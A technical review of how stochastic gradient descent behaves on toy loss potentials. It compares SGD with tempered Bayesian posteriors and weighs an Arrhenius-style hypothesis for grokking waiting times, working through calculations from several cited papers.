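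### Stochastic gradient descent on toy potentials

People usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step moves the parameters by the learning rate η times the slope of the loss on a random batch of B data points. The only noise comes from the choice of batch, and this noise depends on the current parameter values.

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, ran an early experiment on this. Their models predict y = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial and the true relationship is zero, so the potential is Q². Inputs and label noise are standard normal. In the first experiment the potential was

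(w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴

with w₀ = 1.8, η = 0.01 and B = 20. They started 10,000 runs uniformly between the two minima. Within 500 steps almost all of those in the quadratic basin had left it for the quartic one, and the fraction remaining fell exponentially with time.

The mechanism differs from the one behind the posterior's preference for a smaller λ, though the result looks similar. The gradient of the loss on every data point contains the factor Q′(w), which is zero at the top of the barrier. Drift and noise both vanish there, so a continuous path could never cross. SGD crosses only because a finite step can jump over the barrier.

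Long jumps are likely when the learning rate is too large for the curvature. Ordinary gradient descent is unstable at a quadratic minimum if η times the second derivative exceeds 2. The second derivative at −w₀ is 32w₀⁴, which puts the threshold at η ≈ 0.006 for w₀ = 1.8, or at w₀ ≈ 1.58 for η = 0.01. Corlouer and Macé report escapes above roughly η = 0.007 and w₀ = 1.6. (Their loss has a factor of ½ that their printed gradient lacks. Including it would move the thresholds to 0.012 and 1.88, a much worse match.)

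Instability would also explain why changing the batch size had little effect, and why moving the minima apart made escape easier even though it raised the barrier. Both findings are odd if noise drives the crossing. Increasing w₀ from 1.6 to 1.8 doubles the barrier from 24 to 48, which would make escape far slower under Langevin dynamics. Corlouer and Macé attribute the escapes to rare batches that throw a run far from the minimum, and they too conclude that sharpness matters more than barrier height. Under either explanation, runs leave the quadratic minimum because it is sharp. Curvature affects only the constant term of the free energy, so the experiment is weak evidence that SGD selects for λ.

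The next experiment used (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, where both minima are degenerate. The posterior eventually concentrates at the sixth-power minimum, but no run that started in the other basin left it. Both minima have zero curvature, so there is no instability to drive runs out.

The two-dimensional experiments use a potential with no barrier between its minima. The potential (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² is zero along the line w₁ = 0, with λ = ⅓ at the origin and λ = ½ elsewhere on the line. SGD zigzagged across the line and drifted towards the origin, slowing down as it approached. This slowing is expected, because batch noise keeps w₁² near η/B along the line, so w₂ drifts at about −4η²w₂³/B per step. From w₂ = 1, with η = 0.01 and B = 20, 5,000 steps would bring w₂ only to 0.91. Langevin dynamics on the same potential speeds up towards the origin, because its w₁ spreads out more as the valley widens.

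On (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, the runs reached the line w₁ = 0 and stopped, because Q′ is zero everywhere on this line and every batch therefore gives a zero gradient. The posterior slowly concentrates at the origin instead. It does so slowly because the origin has the same λ as the rest of the line, ¼, and differs only in having m = 2. With 5,000 data points, the posterior density of w₂ is only about three times higher at the origin than at a distance of 1.

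The potential w₁²w₂² falls between these two cases. If a model predicts y = w₁w₂x, one SGD step on the squared error multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product w₁w₂. Gradient flow conserves this difference, but SGD slowly shrinks it. Near an axis, g² averages 4/B, so with the settings above, the distance to the crossing halves about every 69,000 steps.

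In an appendix, Corlouer and Macé show that for models linear in the input, the covariance of the batch noise near a minimum is proportional to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Degenerate directions therefore get no noise at the minimum, which makes them "sticky". They caution that large networks usually stop training near saddle points, not minima.

### SGD as a tempered posterior

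A tempered posterior is one with the likelihood raised to a power β, as in Plummer's experiments. Whether SGD samples from one depends largely on its noise. Take a quadratic minimum in one dimension with second derivative H, and let C be the variance of the slope between single data points. For small η, SGD settles into a cloud around the minimum with variance

ηC/(2BH).

If C is the same everywhere, the variance is proportional to 1/H, as in a posterior, and the temperature is ηC/(2B). But if C equals H, as it does at the true parameter of a regular model, H cancels and the variance is η/(2B) at both sharp and flat minima.

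The online notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* report an excellent match between the two distributions for a normal model with 200 data points, B = 10 and η = 0.1. The two parameters, the mean and the log of the standard deviation, have curvatures of 1 and 2, so the missing dependence on H is hard to see in a plot.

The second model in the notes is a mixture of two normal distributions close to a singular point. The SGD average, (0.31, 0.20), was much closer to the posterior mean, (0.34, 0.24), than to the best-fitting parameter, (0.49, 0.14). According to the notes, the quadratic theory fails here, partly because it predicts variances ten times too large, but their formula omits a factor of η = 0.1. With that factor restored, the predicted variances are 0.0052 and 0.0004, against measured values of 0.0045 and 0.0005. The theory's predictions for the centre and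 direction of the SGD cloud are still wrong.

Some work on grokking assumes the noise is uniform. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), for example, obtains a tempered posterior by treating the noise covariance as slowly varying and replacing it with the identity matrix. *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) allows the noise to vary, and proves that in the long run SGD concentrates exponentially around the state of lowest "energy", with the learning rate as the temperature. This energy depends on the noise as well as the loss, so its lowest state need not be the global minimum of the loss. The theorem requires some noise in every direction at every point, so it does not apply to the toy models above.

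Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to bring λ into the account. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where narrow channels slow a particle down. Two quantities describe the motion near a parameter: λ, for the volume of low-loss parameters, and a "spectral dimension" d_s, for how quickly SGD spreads through that volume. Together they give a diffusion coefficient

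D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length scale over which the model averages. The steady state is proportional to exp(−γL/D), with γ a constant tied to the learning rate. Raising that density to a suitable power gives back the likelihood, so SGD samples from a posterior whose temperature depends on how accessible the region is.

The derivation requires D, and hence λ, to be roughly constant over the region. It therefore describes the cloud inside either the quadratic or the quartic well, but not how runs divide between the two. In the ICLR 2026 version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists".

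One of their tests checks that d_s is at most λ, and it holds for language and vision models as well as small networks. They calculate d_s by fitting the distance travelled to a power of time and multiplying the exponent by 2λ, so the inequality holds whenever the exponent is at most ½, whatever λ is. The result supports slow diffusion, with fits that explain 98% or more of the variation, but it does not test the role of λ.

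The more direct test used 500 training runs of a small network on 512 data points. Hennick and De Baerdemacker grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the proportion in each cluster with that in samples from Langevin dynamics. SGD favoured one cluster more than the samples did before tempering, but afterwards the two nearly agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. This agreement calls for caution because they chose ξ = 0.5 by fitting the SGD results and started the Langevin chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and λ. Langevin dynamics crosses barriers slowly, so the chains may have sampled only the neighbourhoods where they began.

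The treatment of noise is the weakest step. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from Gaussian noise with covariance proportional to the Hessian, as Corlouer and Macé find, and then replace the covariance with a single number. They prove that the error of this replacement vanishes for small learning rates or large batches. But the noise itself vanishes in the same limit, so the proof does not show that the remaining noise is even approximately equal in all directions. On (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, a single positive number would let SGD diffuse along the line w₁ = 0 to the origin, but the actual runs stood still on that line.

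### An Arrhenius law for waiting times

Lakkapragada's hypothesis about the waiting time before grokking adapts Arrhenius's law from chemistry, in which a reaction's rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier. The hypothesis replaces the barrier with the difference in free energy between the start and the end, and it fitted 168 training runs poorly.

This substitution loses information because the free energy difference determines only the ratio of the crossing times in the two directions, not either time by itself. For the potential (w+1)²(w−1)⁴ at n = 10, the quartic minimum's free energy is lower by 1.6 nats, and the mean crossing time from the quadratic minimum is e^13. At n = 20 the difference is only slightly larger, at 1.8 nats, but the time is e^27. If barriers vary between training runs, a plot of waiting time against free energy difference should scatter widely, which is another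 possible reason for the poor fit.

The direction of the fitted line is also hard to interpret. Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula as printed gives an upward slope for any positive effective temperature. In a second test, on 60 runs of the Toy Model of Superposition, the line sloped upward, but a cruder way of detecting transitions reversed the slope, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. The paper lists a method for estimating free energy barriers as future work.

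The accounts differ most in what they assume about gradient noise.

| Account | Gradient noise |
|---|---|
| Wang and Zhu, Larsson | Equal in every direction and at every point |
| Azizian and colleagues | Varies, but present in every direction everywhere |
| Corlouer and Macé | Proportional to the Hessian near a minimum, so absent along degenerate directions |
| Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Proportional to the Hessian, then replaced by one number per region |
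| Lakkapragada | No explicit model, one effective temperature for all runs |

Wang and Zhu, Corlouer and Macé, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker agree that a learner tends to linger in degenerate regions. It lingers under uniform noise because these regions are large, and under batch noise also because the noise dies away there. The two explanations predict different behavior when the learner has not yet reached the most degenerate point. Uniform noise moves it there along any connected set of minima, but batch noise can leave it stuck partway.

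Hennick and De Baerdemacker also disagree with Lakkapragada about whether the path matters. In their porous picture, SGD finds some solutions more often than sampling from the posterior would because others are hard to reach, whereas Lakkapragada's law depends only on the two endpoints. The toy potentials favour Hennick and De Baerdemacker's view, because gradient flow, Langevin dynamics and SGD can start at the same point on the same loss and end up in different places, even though each minimum has the same free energy under all three.
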